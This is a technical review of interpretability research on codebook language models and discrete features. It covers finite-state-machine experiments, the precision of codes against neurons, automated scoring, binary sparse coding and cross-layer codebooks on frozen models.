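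Most of this improvement seems to come from the extra layers that process groups of tokens, and only a small part from the discrete codes. At the 410M size, ContextLM, a similar model that predicts ahead without a codebook, reached a perplexity of 8.67 on one text collection, slightly better than ConceptLM, though ConceptLM did better on most of the others. Liu, Song and colleagues also trained a smaller ConceptLM without the two losses that fit the codes and train the concept prediction. Its perplexity on web text was 12.64 with or without them, while its average accuracy on the nine tests was 40.3 per cent with them and 39.6 per cent without.

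## Codes in a model trained on a finite state machine

Nobody has a complete list of the features a model of English should represent, so the codes of an English codebook model can't be checked against one. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on TokFSM, a synthetic dataset generated by a finite state machine. This is their only experiment in which the true features are known.

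### The task

The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten successors, picked at random when the machine was set up, and the machine moves to each with probability 0.1. A sequence records up to 64 moves, with every state written as two digits and no separators. The model receives the states 18, 00 and 39 as the six tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3 and 9.

The model alternates between predicting the first digit of the next state and predicting the second. In the published examples, 46, 59, 74 and 87 all follow 40, so after 40 the model should predict a 4, 5, 7 or 8, or the first digit of one of the other six successors. If that digit is a 5, the model must use both the 40 and the 5 to predict the second digit. A model that has learned the machine must therefore distinguish 100 states, and also the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it.

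Because the moves are random, even a perfect model would predict only roughly 47 per cent of the digits correctly. Its loss would be about 1.15 per digit, since a choice among ten equally likely successors has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, spread over two digits. The share of valid transitions, or how often the model moves to a permitted successor when it generates a sequence itself, is a more informative measure. Digits chosen at random would produce valid transitions 10 per cent of the time.

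### Accuracy with and without codebooks

All the models have four layers, four attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

| Codebooks on | $k$ | Codes per codebook | Loss | Correct digits | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
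| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

Codebooks on the attention heads alone do almost no harm, but once the MLP blocks are quantized too, the model needs many active codes to recover. (The number of codes per codebook also varies between the rows, so the improvement isn't due to $k$ alone.)

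Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the model in the third row. With $k = 1$, it is the easiest to interpret because each head and each MLP block outputs exactly one code per token. It is also the worst model in the table, with more than a third of its moves invalid.

The model probably follows real sequences better than its score on generated sequences suggests. If a model gives the valid successors a total probability of $p$, its loss per transition is at least $\ln 10 - \ln p$. The model's loss of 1.269 per digit is about 0.12 above the optimum, or 0.24 per transition, which implies that $p$ averages at least 79 per cent on real sequences. The lower score on generated sequences may come from compounding errors, since one invalid move puts the model in a context that never occurred in training.

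### Codes for digits, states and combinations

To find out what each code represents, Tamkin and colleagues looked at the tokens that activate it. In the first MLP block, which receives information only from the current token, the codes correspond to single digits. For example, one code is active on every 1.

The other three MLP blocks contain two families of codes, which match the two kinds of prediction. State codes activate on the second digit of a particular state. For example, one code in the third block activates on the 0 of 40, whatever came before 40. State-plus-digit codes activate on the first digit of a state when it follows a particular other state, such as a 3 after 82. The same block therefore represents different information at first and second digits, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against saying without qualification that a layer "stores" some concept.

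Some attention-head codes are active on all states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. These states are unrelated in the machine, and Tamkin and colleagues wonder whether such codes are part of a circuit that later identifies the state or a leftover of training. The first explanation seems plausible, because at the second digit of 51 the model can identify the state only if an attention head has passed along information about the 5.

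Some codes fit the machine less well. One code in the second MLP block activates on a 9 that follows 4 and 8, both in 04-89, where the 9 completes the state 89, and in 48-90, where it begins a successor of 48. The code therefore responds to the digits 489 regardless of where the states begin. Other codes activate without any known pattern.

The MLP codebooks replace activations with 128 dimensions, which Tamkin and colleagues count as the layer's neurons. They argue that the codebooks must have separated features that were spread over many neurons, since there are far more features than neurons. This holds for the 686 combinations of state and digit, but the 100 states could each have their own dimension. The state codes are therefore weaker evidence about superposition than the state-plus-digit codes.

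### How precisely a code picks out a state

A code is either on or off, so it can serve as a detector for a state. If a code is active 100 times and the machine is in state 42 for 97 of them, the code's precision for state 42 is 97 per cent. Its recall is the share of all occurrences of state 42 in the data for which the code is active. A neuron's output is graded, so it needs a threshold to serve as a detector, and raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. To compare neurons with a code fairly, Tamkin and colleagues set each neuron's threshold so that its recall equalled the code's, then took the neuron with the highest precision.

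The state codes had an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neurons, even though the search over neurons favoured the neurons. But a single neuron is a weak baseline for a continuous network, because a state could have a clear direction of its own in the 128-dimensional space and still show up poorly in each coordinate, as the features in the pentagon of "Toy Models of Superposition" do. A linear classifier trained on all 128 coordinates would have been a stronger baseline.

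Several codes for the same state can each have high precision. If the model divided state 42 among five codes, each could have perfect precision but a recall of only 20 per cent. In other cases, one code serves several states. The researchers write in their blog post for the Stanford AI Lab that the model gives almost every state a separate code, but in the paper they write that "in many cases" several states activate the same one. The two statements may describe different layers.

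### Why states share codes in later layers

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it activates on only one state, or on only one combination of a state and a digit. They gave the model all possible openings of two and three digits and measured the share of pure codes in each layer. Purity was very high in what they call the first layer and fell in the later ones. (The "first layer" here is probably the second MLP block, since the first can't tell the states apart.)

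The fourth MLP block has only 247 active codes, which is consistent with this interpretation. If the block responds to all 786 states and combinations, each code has to cover about three of them on average.

Tamkin and colleagues compared the next-digit distributions the model should predict after different combinations of a state and a digit. Combinations that activate the same code had much more similar distributions than randomly chosen ones. They suggest that the network first identifies the current state and then predicts the next digit, when it no longer has to distinguish states that lead to the same prediction.

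The structure of the task makes this likely. Suppose 59 is the only successor of 40 that begins with a 5. After 40 and a 5, the next digit must be 9. The same is true after any other combination of state and first digit that leaves only one successor, if that successor ends in 9. With ten successors drawn at random, roughly 400 of the 686 combinations should leave only one possible next digit. Since there are only ten digits to predict, a last layer that represents only the next digit could handle all of these combinations with ten codes, and the purity measure would count nearly all of those codes as impure.

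Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found something similar in transformers without codebooks. They trained small models on sequences from machines whose state an observer can only infer, and used linear regression to look for the observer's belief, meaning the probability of each state given the tokens so far. In one task, every third bit is 1 if exactly one of the two random bits before it is 1. An observer of this sequence can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. The regression recovered these beliefs from the combined activations of all layers, but not from the last layer alone. In another task, in which different beliefs give different predictions, it recovered them from the last layer.

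So a drop in purity towards the output may be a sign that the network is working correctly, and a code in a late layer may be better described by what it predicts than by the input that activates it. But sharing codes can also cause mistakes, because states that share a code have similar but not always identical successors. If the model can't tell these states apart, it will sometimes move to a successor of the wrong one. This could explain part of the drop to 63.7 per cent valid transitions. A shortage of codes can't explain the drop, because thousands went unused.

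### Replacing one state's code with another's

A code could track a state perfectly without affecting the output. To test for this, Tamkin and colleagues ran the model on a sequence, replaced the active code at one position with a code for a different state, and computed the rest of the forward pass. If the model uses the code, its prediction should change to fit the new state.

They measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ by way of their average $M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$:

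$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad D(P \,\Vert\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Suppose the original state leads to a first digit of 1 or 5 with equal probability, and the new state to 5 or 9. Over the digits 1, 5 and 9, the distributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and their average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Each distribution has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the average, so the JSD is 0.5. If the model predicts (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) after the swap, its JSD from the new state's distribution is about 0.05. Tamkin and colleagues divide this by the JSD before the intervention, so the swap would score about 0.11, where 1 means no change and 0 means a perfect match.

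Replacing the state codes in every MLP block that has them moved the model's prediction almost entirely to the new state. Replacing the state-plus-digit codes instead made the prediction nearly identical to the one for the new state. Replacing the code in only one MLP block, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. These results are averages over 500 random transitions.

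It makes sense that swapping the code in a single block isn't enough. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all blocks, so after one swap it contains one vector for the new state and two for the old. Changing this model's behavior requires finding the matching codes in several blocks, and an explanation based on one layer would miss most of the mechanism.

The test shows convincingly that the codes affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that codes are separable parts of an activation. With $k = 1$, the code is the block's whole output, so a swap replaces everything the block contributes at that position. In a model with $k = 8$, seven other codes would remain active alongside the new one. Copying the complete MLP outputs from a run on a different state would probably also change the prediction in an ordinary transformer. With a codebook, though, one fixed vector per block works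 in any context, and a person can look it up by name.

### How far the result reaches

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran a related test on an unmodified transformer. He trained two-layer models on sequences from a machine with four hidden states and six symbols. In the easy version, most symbols strongly suggest one state, and in the hard version, every state produces all six symbols at similar rates. After training, he sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster with a state, and forced a state by replacing an activation with the average of that state's cluster. The table gives the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the correct distribution for the forced state, so lower is better.

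| Version | No intervention | Right cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium versions, forcing a state works without any codebook, but less completely than in TokFSM. In the hard version, the wrong cluster works as well as the right one, so the clusters no longer act as states.

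TokFSM is on the easy side of this range, because the last two digits always reveal the state once the model knows where states begin, so its results need a control. X also clustered the activations of untrained networks and used the clusters to estimate how the machine moves between states. In the easy version, the error was 0.120 for untrained networks and 0.114 for trained ones, while shuffled labels gave 0.379. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where the error was 0.221 with training and 0.271 without. Even random weights preserve much of what is plainly visible in the input. Tamkin and colleagues don't report a control with an untrained network for TokFSM, so it's unclear how much of the codes' precision comes from what the network learned. This is less of a concern for the swap test, because an untrained network has no correct predictions to switch between.

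TokFSM is also easy because the machine is in only one state at a time, which suits a codebook that activates one code at a time. Text about a frightened girl in a burning house, by contrast, has many features at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test of sparse autoencoders, with known features. Each synthetic activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined a few of 3,200 random directions. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. The fourth type found nearly all of them in one of the settings. Nobody seems to have tested codebook features this way.

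Tamkin and colleagues describe the TokFSM model's codes only for $k = 1$, though the model makes 91.5 per cent valid transitions with 16 active codes per codebook and nearly matches the original with 128. The most useful follow-up might be to examine the codes at $k = 16$. If the state codes were just as precise there, the weakness of the $k = 1$ model would hardly matter. If the state were instead spread over combinations of 16 codes, the readability at $k = 1$ would depend on a bottleneck tight enough to damage the model.

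## What codes stand for in ordinary text

Stories and encyclopedia articles have no list of states to check codes against, so people have to guess what a code represents from the text where it is active. The guesses below are about codes in the one-layer model of children's stories and the 24-layer Wikipedia model. In the main versions of both models, the codebooks are on the attention heads and $k = 8$.

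### Reading a code

To interpret a code, Tamkin and colleagues collect many passages in which it is active and look for what the passages have in common. If a code is active mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", they would guess it relates to fire. Codes are easier to interpret this way than neurons because they are either on or off. A neuron that responds strongly to fire may also respond weakly to many other things, and later layers could be using those weak responses.

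They also built a web tool, the *Code Browser* on Hugging Face, which lists the tokens on which a code is active, with five tokens of context on each side by default. The paper prints a few passages for each of ten codes, including these:

| Label | Model | Words in the printed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Names beginning with B | Wikipedia, layer 2 | Bahamas, Boulting, Bockscar |
| Years in the 2000s | Wikipedia, layer 5 | 2010, 2011, 2014 |
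| Evaluative words | Wikipedia, layer 5 | well, successfully, excellent |
| Months after a preposition | Wikipedia, layer 8 | August, September, December |
| Units of area | Wikipedia, layer 10 | square miles, square metres |
| Negative emotions | Stories | scared, nervous, fearful |
| Fire | Stories | fire, lighters, bottles, hurt |

The codes represent different kinds of properties. The B code depends on spelling, while the month code depends on both a word's meaning and its place in the sentence. The fire code depends on the topic of a whole passage. In one story, a mother warns that fire is not a toy, and the code is active on "fire" and on most of the next sentence, including "It can hurt you".

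The labels are still guesses, and the printed passages often fit other labels just as well. The month passages mention only August, September and December, so they would also fit "months in the second half of the year". The three evaluative words are all positive, so they would also fit "praise". Tamkin and colleagues read more passages than they printed and probably had better evidence for their labels, but a few well-chosen examples can make a label look more certain than it is.

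All five printed Wikipedia codes come from the first ten of the model's 24 layers. With so few examples, this could be chance. But late codes may also be harder to interpret from the words where they are active if they group inputs by what comes next, as the late codes of the finite-state-machine model seem to do.

### Codes that are active beside the telling word

Some codes are active near the words that express a concept, but not on those words. Tamkin and colleagues describe a code for fighting that may be active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". In the printed passages, the code is active on "quarrel loudly" in one story, and in another it is active on "the" in "fighting over the thread" but not on "fighting". A code labelled "discovered/found" is active on "showed", "need" and "the", each time a few words after "found" or "discovered", and never on those two words.

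Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed. The position of the codebooks allows this, since a code at "the" can describe something that an attention head has just fetched from an earlier "fighting". It can't describe anything that comes later, so if a code is active on the first word of "the quarrel", something earlier in the story must have activated it.

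To interpret a code, a reader therefore needs the surrounding text as well as the active tokens, because "showed", "need" and "the" would look random if listed alone.

### The test against neurons

Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons in the Wikipedia model. They picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning and wrote a regular expression, or text pattern, for each. For the code active on years beginning with 2, the pattern was a 2 followed by three more digits. They treated the pattern as the truth and measured the code's precision, the share of the tokens on which the code was active that matched the pattern.

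As in the finite-state-machine test, they set each neuron's threshold so that its recall equalled the code's, then chose the most precise neuron. Suppose the pattern matches 1,500 tokens, and the code is active on 1,000 tokens, 900 of which match. The code's precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. They would then set each neuron's threshold so that its activation exceeds the threshold on 900 matching tokens. If the best neuron's activation exceeds its threshold on 1,600 tokens, including those 900, its precision is 56 per cent.

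On average, the codes' precision was more than 30 per cent higher than that of the best neurons, though the paper doesn't say whether this means percentage points. This supports the claim that some codes track simple properties of text more precisely than any single neuron does, but several features of the test make the size of the gap hard to interpret.

The most important limitation of the comparison is the choice of patterns. Each pattern describes a code that someone had already judged to be clear, so the codes were almost guaranteed high precision, while the neurons had to match patterns written for codes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a possible "slight bias" in favour of codes and reply that they searched every neuron in the network for the best match. The search helps the neurons but doesn't remove the bias, because the test could not include a pattern that some neuron matches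 well but no code does.

The search was also smaller than the paper suggests. The paper mentions 410 million neurons, but that is the number of parameters. The code that Tamkin and colleagues published for the test searches the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, which come to 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per token. It leaves out the neurons inside the MLP blocks, which would probably have been stronger competitors. The nonlinear function acts on each of those neurons separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, whereas the block outputs come straight after a matrix multiplication, which can mix features across all coordinates.

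Errors in the patterns probably matter less. The pattern for countries, for instance, lists only some countries and spellings. If a code is active on 100 country names and the pattern recognizes 80 of them, the measured precision is 80 per cent when it should be 100. But the same pattern also lowers the neurons' scores, so the comparison between codes and neurons is less affected than the individual scores.

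The test can only include codes whose meaning fits a pattern at a single token. A code for fighting that is active on "the" would score poorly against a list of fighting words, even if a person could easily tell what it represents. The results therefore apply to the simplest codes. Codes that follow a topic, such as the fire code, would need a different test.

A fairer comparison of codes and neurons would use patterns that were not chosen to fit either. The *Code Browser* already supports this kind of search for codes. A user can enter any pattern, such as "he", "she" or "they", and the tool lists the codes that match it with a precision above a chosen threshold, 90 per cent by default. With a few hundred patterns from a grammar book and a list of topics, one could count how often the best code beats the best neuron.

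### How many codes have a clear meaning

Tamkin and colleagues do not report what share of codes a person can interpret. They write that most codes in their single-layer models had a comprehensible meaning, but many in larger models did not. In their Stanford AI Lab blog post, they say that many codes in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance", and hope that more effort or better training will help. Ferrao and colleagues object that the evidence for interpretability is mainly qualitative.

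The paper gives examples for only five of the 3.84 million codes in the Wikipedia model's 384 codebooks, which is a serious gap. Those five show that readable codes exist, but they reveal very little about a typical code. If some of the codes active in a prediction don't make sense, an explanation based on them would be incomplete.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that larger models represent more features, so they may need larger codebooks. Codes could also be hard to interpret because a head always switches on eight of them, however poorly they match, and the reader sees all eight marked as "on". If poor matches are common, many codes will have scattered activations with no common theme. A larger codebook wouldn't fix that, but letting $k$ vary from token to token might. Tamkin and colleagues also mention that option, though they are unsure that either change would be enough.

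### When one code does not have one meaning

A code with a convincing label may still have a second meaning. The finite-state-machine model had codes that several states shared, and Tamkin and colleagues say that language models have similar cases. If a second meaning accounts for 1 per cent of a code's activations, a random sample of 100 of those activations has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The label would nearly always be right, but anyone who used the code to detect a topic, or switched it on to change the text, could get an unexpected result.

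A network can also spread one meaning over several codes. Tamkin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. Code 1 would then be active in passages about happiness and in passages about cars, so a reader studying it alone would find no sensible label. They argue that such schemes are hard for the network to learn, because the layer picks codes simply by their cosine similarity to the activation.

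That argument is only partly convincing. The selection rule limits which sets of codes a head can activate, but later layers receive the sum of the codes, and a neuron can easily respond only when two particular vectors are both in that sum. With eight active codes per head, the network has plenty of pairs to use. Finding out how often it uses them would take an experiment. Tamkin and colleagues propose looking for codes that are regularly active together, which might belong to a single feature.

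A milder kind of spreading clearly occurs. For the steering experiments, 18 codes for football were identified in the Wikipedia model, in only 8 attention heads, so some heads must have several. The label "months after a preposition" also implies that months elsewhere in a sentence activate other codes, or none. These codes are still readable, but finding one code for a concept doesn't reveal everything the model does with that concept. Deleting one football code would probably leave most of the model's information about football in place.

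Assigning the same word to different codes can capture a useful distinction. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* describes a codebook fitted to a frozen classifier of film reviews, in which the word "entertainment" goes to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Of the tokens assigned to the first code, 91 per cent come from negative reviews, and of those assigned to the second, 97 per cent come from positive ones. The distinction is useful because the two uses of the word mean different things when the task is to classify reviews.

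### Automated scoring

Reading 3.84 million codes at one minute each would take 64,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work. Researchers have the same problem with sparse autoencoders and have begun to use language models to do the reading. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a pipeline in which one language model writes an explanation of each feature and a language model then helps score the explanation.

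The research group EleutherAI treats the explanation as a classifier, which should predict where the feature is active with both high precision and high recall. Tamkin and colleagues instead took the text pattern as the truth and measured how often the code agreed with it, whereas automated scoring measures how well the explanation predicts the feature. The precision they report for a code is therefore the recall of its explanation, which can be high even if the explanation is much too broad. If a code were active only on years in reports of cycling races, "years in the 2000s" would cover every activation and get a perfect score, yet it would wrongly predict activity on most other years.

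EleutherAI also multiplies a feature's direction by the model's final matrix to see which tokens the feature makes more likely, and uses those tokens to refine the feature's explanation. The same calculation would suit codes well, since each code adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. It might reveal the meaning of some codes in late layers that seem uninterpretable from their inputs.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows text patterns with a structured language for describing features. The language combines exact words with categories, so a description can specify, for example, a political title followed by a last name. Its descriptions were as accurate as ones in ordinary English, and more concise. The language could precisely express a label such as "months after a preposition".

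Nobody appears to have published automated scores for the codes of a codebook language model. On-off codes should be easier to score than graded features, because they need no threshold for which activations are strong enough to count. Quirke and colleagues have scored on-off features automatically, but on frozen models.

The other scores for discrete codes also come from frozen models and are modest. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, four language models judged how well the words or sentences grouped under a code supported a classifier's prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) to 3 (good). The codes averaged 1.89, compared with 1.80 for a sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for clustering. The judges agreed strongly on toxic comments but only weakly on news articles.

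In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, language models ranked learned codes against two standard clustering methods on nine model-dataset pairs. The codes ranked first on five pairs and last on two.

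## Discrete codes and graded features compared on frozen models

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a codebook model has features that are either on or off, and the network has learned to work with them. Researchers can test whether discreteness alone makes features clearer by freezing a language model and describing the same activations once with on-off features and once with graded ones.

### Features as points and as directions

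Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a feature is a direction and that its strength carries meaning. For example, the activation for a very happy text extends further along the "happy" direction than the activation for a mildly happy one. Tamkin and colleagues call this view features-as-directions and contrast it with features-as-points, in which a feature is a fixed vector, such as a code, that is either part of the sum or absent.

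They argue that feature strengths are hard to interpret. If the happy feature has a strength of 0.52, which is higher than for 90 per cent of texts, it isn't clear whether the text counts as happy. The number could measure how happy the text is or how confident the network is. A single direction can also hold several features. In one of their examples, a later layer applies a softmax to $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$, where $x$ is the strength. The largest value is $x$ when the strength is 0.5, $2x - 1$ when it is 1.5, and $5x - 7$ when it is 3, so the layer can treat low, medium and high strengths as separate signals.

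Another problem with graded features is that their weak activations may carry hidden information. On-off codes have no weak activations, but information can still be hidden in which codes are on together.

One objection to discrete codes is that properties such as sentiment come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues reply that the network could use different codes for different degrees. This could work even though a codebook layer ignores an activation's length. Suppose the first coordinate measures sentiment and the second measures something else. The activations (1, 2) and (3, 2) point in different directions, so they can select different codes. But if a head outputs only sentiment, (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction and always select the same codes. Using several codes for one property also makes them harder to interpret, because a reader has to work out that they represent degrees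 of the same property.

Tamkin and colleagues add that codebook models predict text well despite the constraint. This is weak evidence that codes can express degrees, because the large model they study most closely still has continuous MLP blocks and predicts text noticeably worse than it would without codebooks.

### Binary Sparse Coding

Quirke and colleagues ran the most direct test of discreteness. They describe a graded feature in the language model SmolLM2-135M that is active inside Python code documentation at most strengths, but in a wide range of unrelated text at its lowest strengths. They hoped that forcing features to be on or off would remove these extra meanings.

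They trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Most of their comparisons use a variant called a skip-transcoder, which computes

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of feature strengths, with all but the $k$ largest set to zero. The binary version sets every remaining positive strength to 1. If two features have strengths of 0.2 and 3, the graded version adds 0.2 times the first feature's vector and 3 times the second's, while the binary version adds each vector once. Both versions also add $W_{\text{skip}}\, x$, a continuous path that lets information bypass the features.

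The language model Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 passages, then used the explanation to classify 100 more. The feature was active in half of these. The detection task was to predict whether the feature was active anywhere in a passage, and the fuzzing task was to predict whether it was active on a highlighted token. The score is the F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

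On-off features matched or outperformed graded ones on the fuzzing task in every layer and at every value of $k$ tested in SmolLM2-135M. But when Quirke and colleagues replaced the model's MLP blocks with binary transcoders, the loss rose more than it did with graded transcoders. Some on-off features were also active very often. In one layer, the most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no graded feature was active on more than 10 per cent. The very frequent features tended to have low scores, and the one the researchers examined closely had no recognizable theme.

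A simple average over features hides this problem. Suppose 99 features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and one feature is active on 50 per cent and scores 0.5. The simple average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.77. With this weighting, on-off features in SmolLM2-135M often scored lower than graded ones. The weighted score is more relevant for explaining a particular prediction, because the active features will usually include frequent ones.

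Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations had simply moved into the very frequent features. They suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, and they don't recommend on-off features for most purposes. However, their own results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, look quite different:

| F1 score, SmolLM2-1.7B | On-off features | Graded features |
|---|---|---|
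| Fuzzing, simple average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, simple average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here on-off features did better by every measure. These figures don't overturn the negative conclusion, because they come from one training run, whereas the smaller model's results are averages over three. But they make it doubtful that the reversal is a general property of language models.

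The scores are also too high. One on-off feature with a perfect score had the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it was inactive on several uses of the word. These failures didn't lower its score because the test used randomly chosen inactive passages, and few random passages mention searching.

In another experiment, Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of a binary transcoder into groups by interpretability score, with about the same number of activations in each group, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the model's loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. Features that people can't interpret therefore seem to affect the loss about as much as most interpretable features, so an explanation that left them out would be seriously incomplete.

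On-off features also did fairly well as detectors. In a test called sparse probing, a classifier has to recognize a concept from only a few features. On-off features scored higher in three of the four layers tested, for example 66.9 against 60.3 in layer 9, and lower in the first layer. (The paper's text describes them as worse until both types had some further training, but its table shows that only for the first layer.)

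Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, got a better result from on-off features by penalizing frequent ones during training. If $p_i$ is the share of a batch in which feature $i$ is on, the penalty is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

plus a term that discourages features from being on together. A feature that is on half the time adds 0.5 to the sum, and one that is on 1 per cent of the time adds 0.07. They report that their method avoids very frequent features and finds more interpretable features than the sparse autoencoders they compared it with. They credit this partly to the way they scale each feature by the information it provides, and they use their own scoring method, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Quirke and colleagues. Still, the very frequent features may owe more to the training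 method than to discreteness.

Codebook models could have the same problem, since a few codes in the model of children's stories are active extremely often. But a codebook model can learn to work without graded values, while a binary transcoder has to approximate a network that learned to use them. Training the network along with the codes made codebook models much more accurate, so the tests on frozen models may underestimate how well discrete features can work.

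### A codebook between two layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* describes the cross-layer VQ-VAE, or CLVQ-VAE, which predicts the activations of a higher layer from those of a lower one through a codebook of 400 codes. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder slightly modifies each word's activation from the lower layer. At least half of the result is always the original activation.
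2. The quantizer replaces this vector with a single code. During training, it picks at random among the five nearest codes, with higher probabilities for closer ones.
3. A decoder, which is a small transformer with six layers, predicts the higher layer's activations for the whole text.

The decoder receives the codes, but it can also attend to the encoder's unquantized vectors. The codebook is not a true bottleneck, because any detail the codes leave out can still reach the decoder through those vectors.

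The researchers tested whether the codes mattered to the model by removing them. For each text, they found the word with the most influence on the model's prediction and looked up its code $c$. They then removed the direction of $c$ from the vector $s$ that represents the whole text:

$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c.$$

For example, removing the direction of (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A classifier trained on the original vectors then predicted the text's label from $s'$. The table shows how far its accuracy fell, as a percentage of the original accuracy. Each cell lists, in order, the results for CLVQ-VAE, clustering, and a sparse autoencoder that also maps one layer to another.

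| Model | Film reviews | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.2 / 28.6 / 50.3 | 32.8 / 38.3 / −0.6 | 86.4 / 46.7 / 54.9 |
| BERT | 35.6 / 6.0 / 43.5 | 18.0 / 15.8 / 7.3 | 13.0 / 10.5 / 55.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.3 / 14.1 / 0.3 | 5.9 / 7.5 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 4.7 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0 / 22.8 / 0.7 | 30.1 / 23.6 / 0.2 | 15.1 / 15.0 / −0.2 |

The researchers had finetuned the older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify these texts. They instead gave instructions to Llama and Qwen, which generate text as the codebook models do. CLVQ-VAE did worst on Llama, where removing a code had little effect and clustering beat it on all three tasks. The problem may be specific to CLVQ-VAE's design, since *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, which also fits a codebook to frozen hidden states, reports its clearest gains on models that generate text.

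Removing the code cut accuracy on film reviews from 88 per cent to 6 per cent, a relative fall of 93 per cent, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much of the prediction a code explains. There are only two labels, so a classifier that had lost all information about the label would still be right about half the time. Removing the code must therefore have pushed most reviews to the wrong label.

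The codes also overlap a great deal in some models. For RoBERTa on news, the average cosine similarity between two codes is 0.91. Removing a code that belongs to other words lowers accuracy from 73 to 29 per cent, while removing the right code lowers it to 10 per cent. Removing the right code had a larger effect in eight of the nine settings where the researchers made this comparison, so the codes are at least partly specific. The comparison did not include Llama.

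The comparison with the sparse autoencoder doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness. The autoencoder had between 24,576 and 65,536 features, compared with 400 codes, and each code is roughly an average of whole activations. The researchers removed the autoencoder's ten most active features, which may take away much less of a text's vector than removing such an average. Clustering also assigns each word to a single group and did far better than the autoencoder on Llama and Qwen, which fits this explanation.

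The abstract states that language-model judges ranked CLVQ-VAE's concepts first in 66.7 per cent of comparisons. This win rate is the share of pairings with another method in which CLVQ-VAE had the higher average rating, however small the margin. The margins were small. A version that reconstructs a single layer averaged only 0.07 points less on the three-point scale.

The study with human readers found a larger difference. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, without seeing the sentences, and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. They guessed correctly 78 per cent of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54 per cent with clustering, which is hardly better than chance. With CLVQ-VAE, they also agreed with one another more often and felt more confident. This is good evidence that people can use the codes, though with only 19 sentences,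 each one accounts for about five percentage points. Both methods sort words into discrete groups, and the study didn't include word clouds from a sparse autoencoder, so it can't show that discrete features are easier to read than graded ones.

The researchers also trained a version whose decoder receives only the codes, which is closer to a codebook built into a model. They tested it in nine settings, again without Llama, and the original design did better in seven of them. The difference was largest for BERT:

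| Fall in accuracy for BERT (%) | Decoder also sees unquantized vectors | Decoder sees only codes |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 35.6 | 8.3 |
| Toxic comments | 18.0 | 2.7 |
| News topics | 13.0 | 0.2 |

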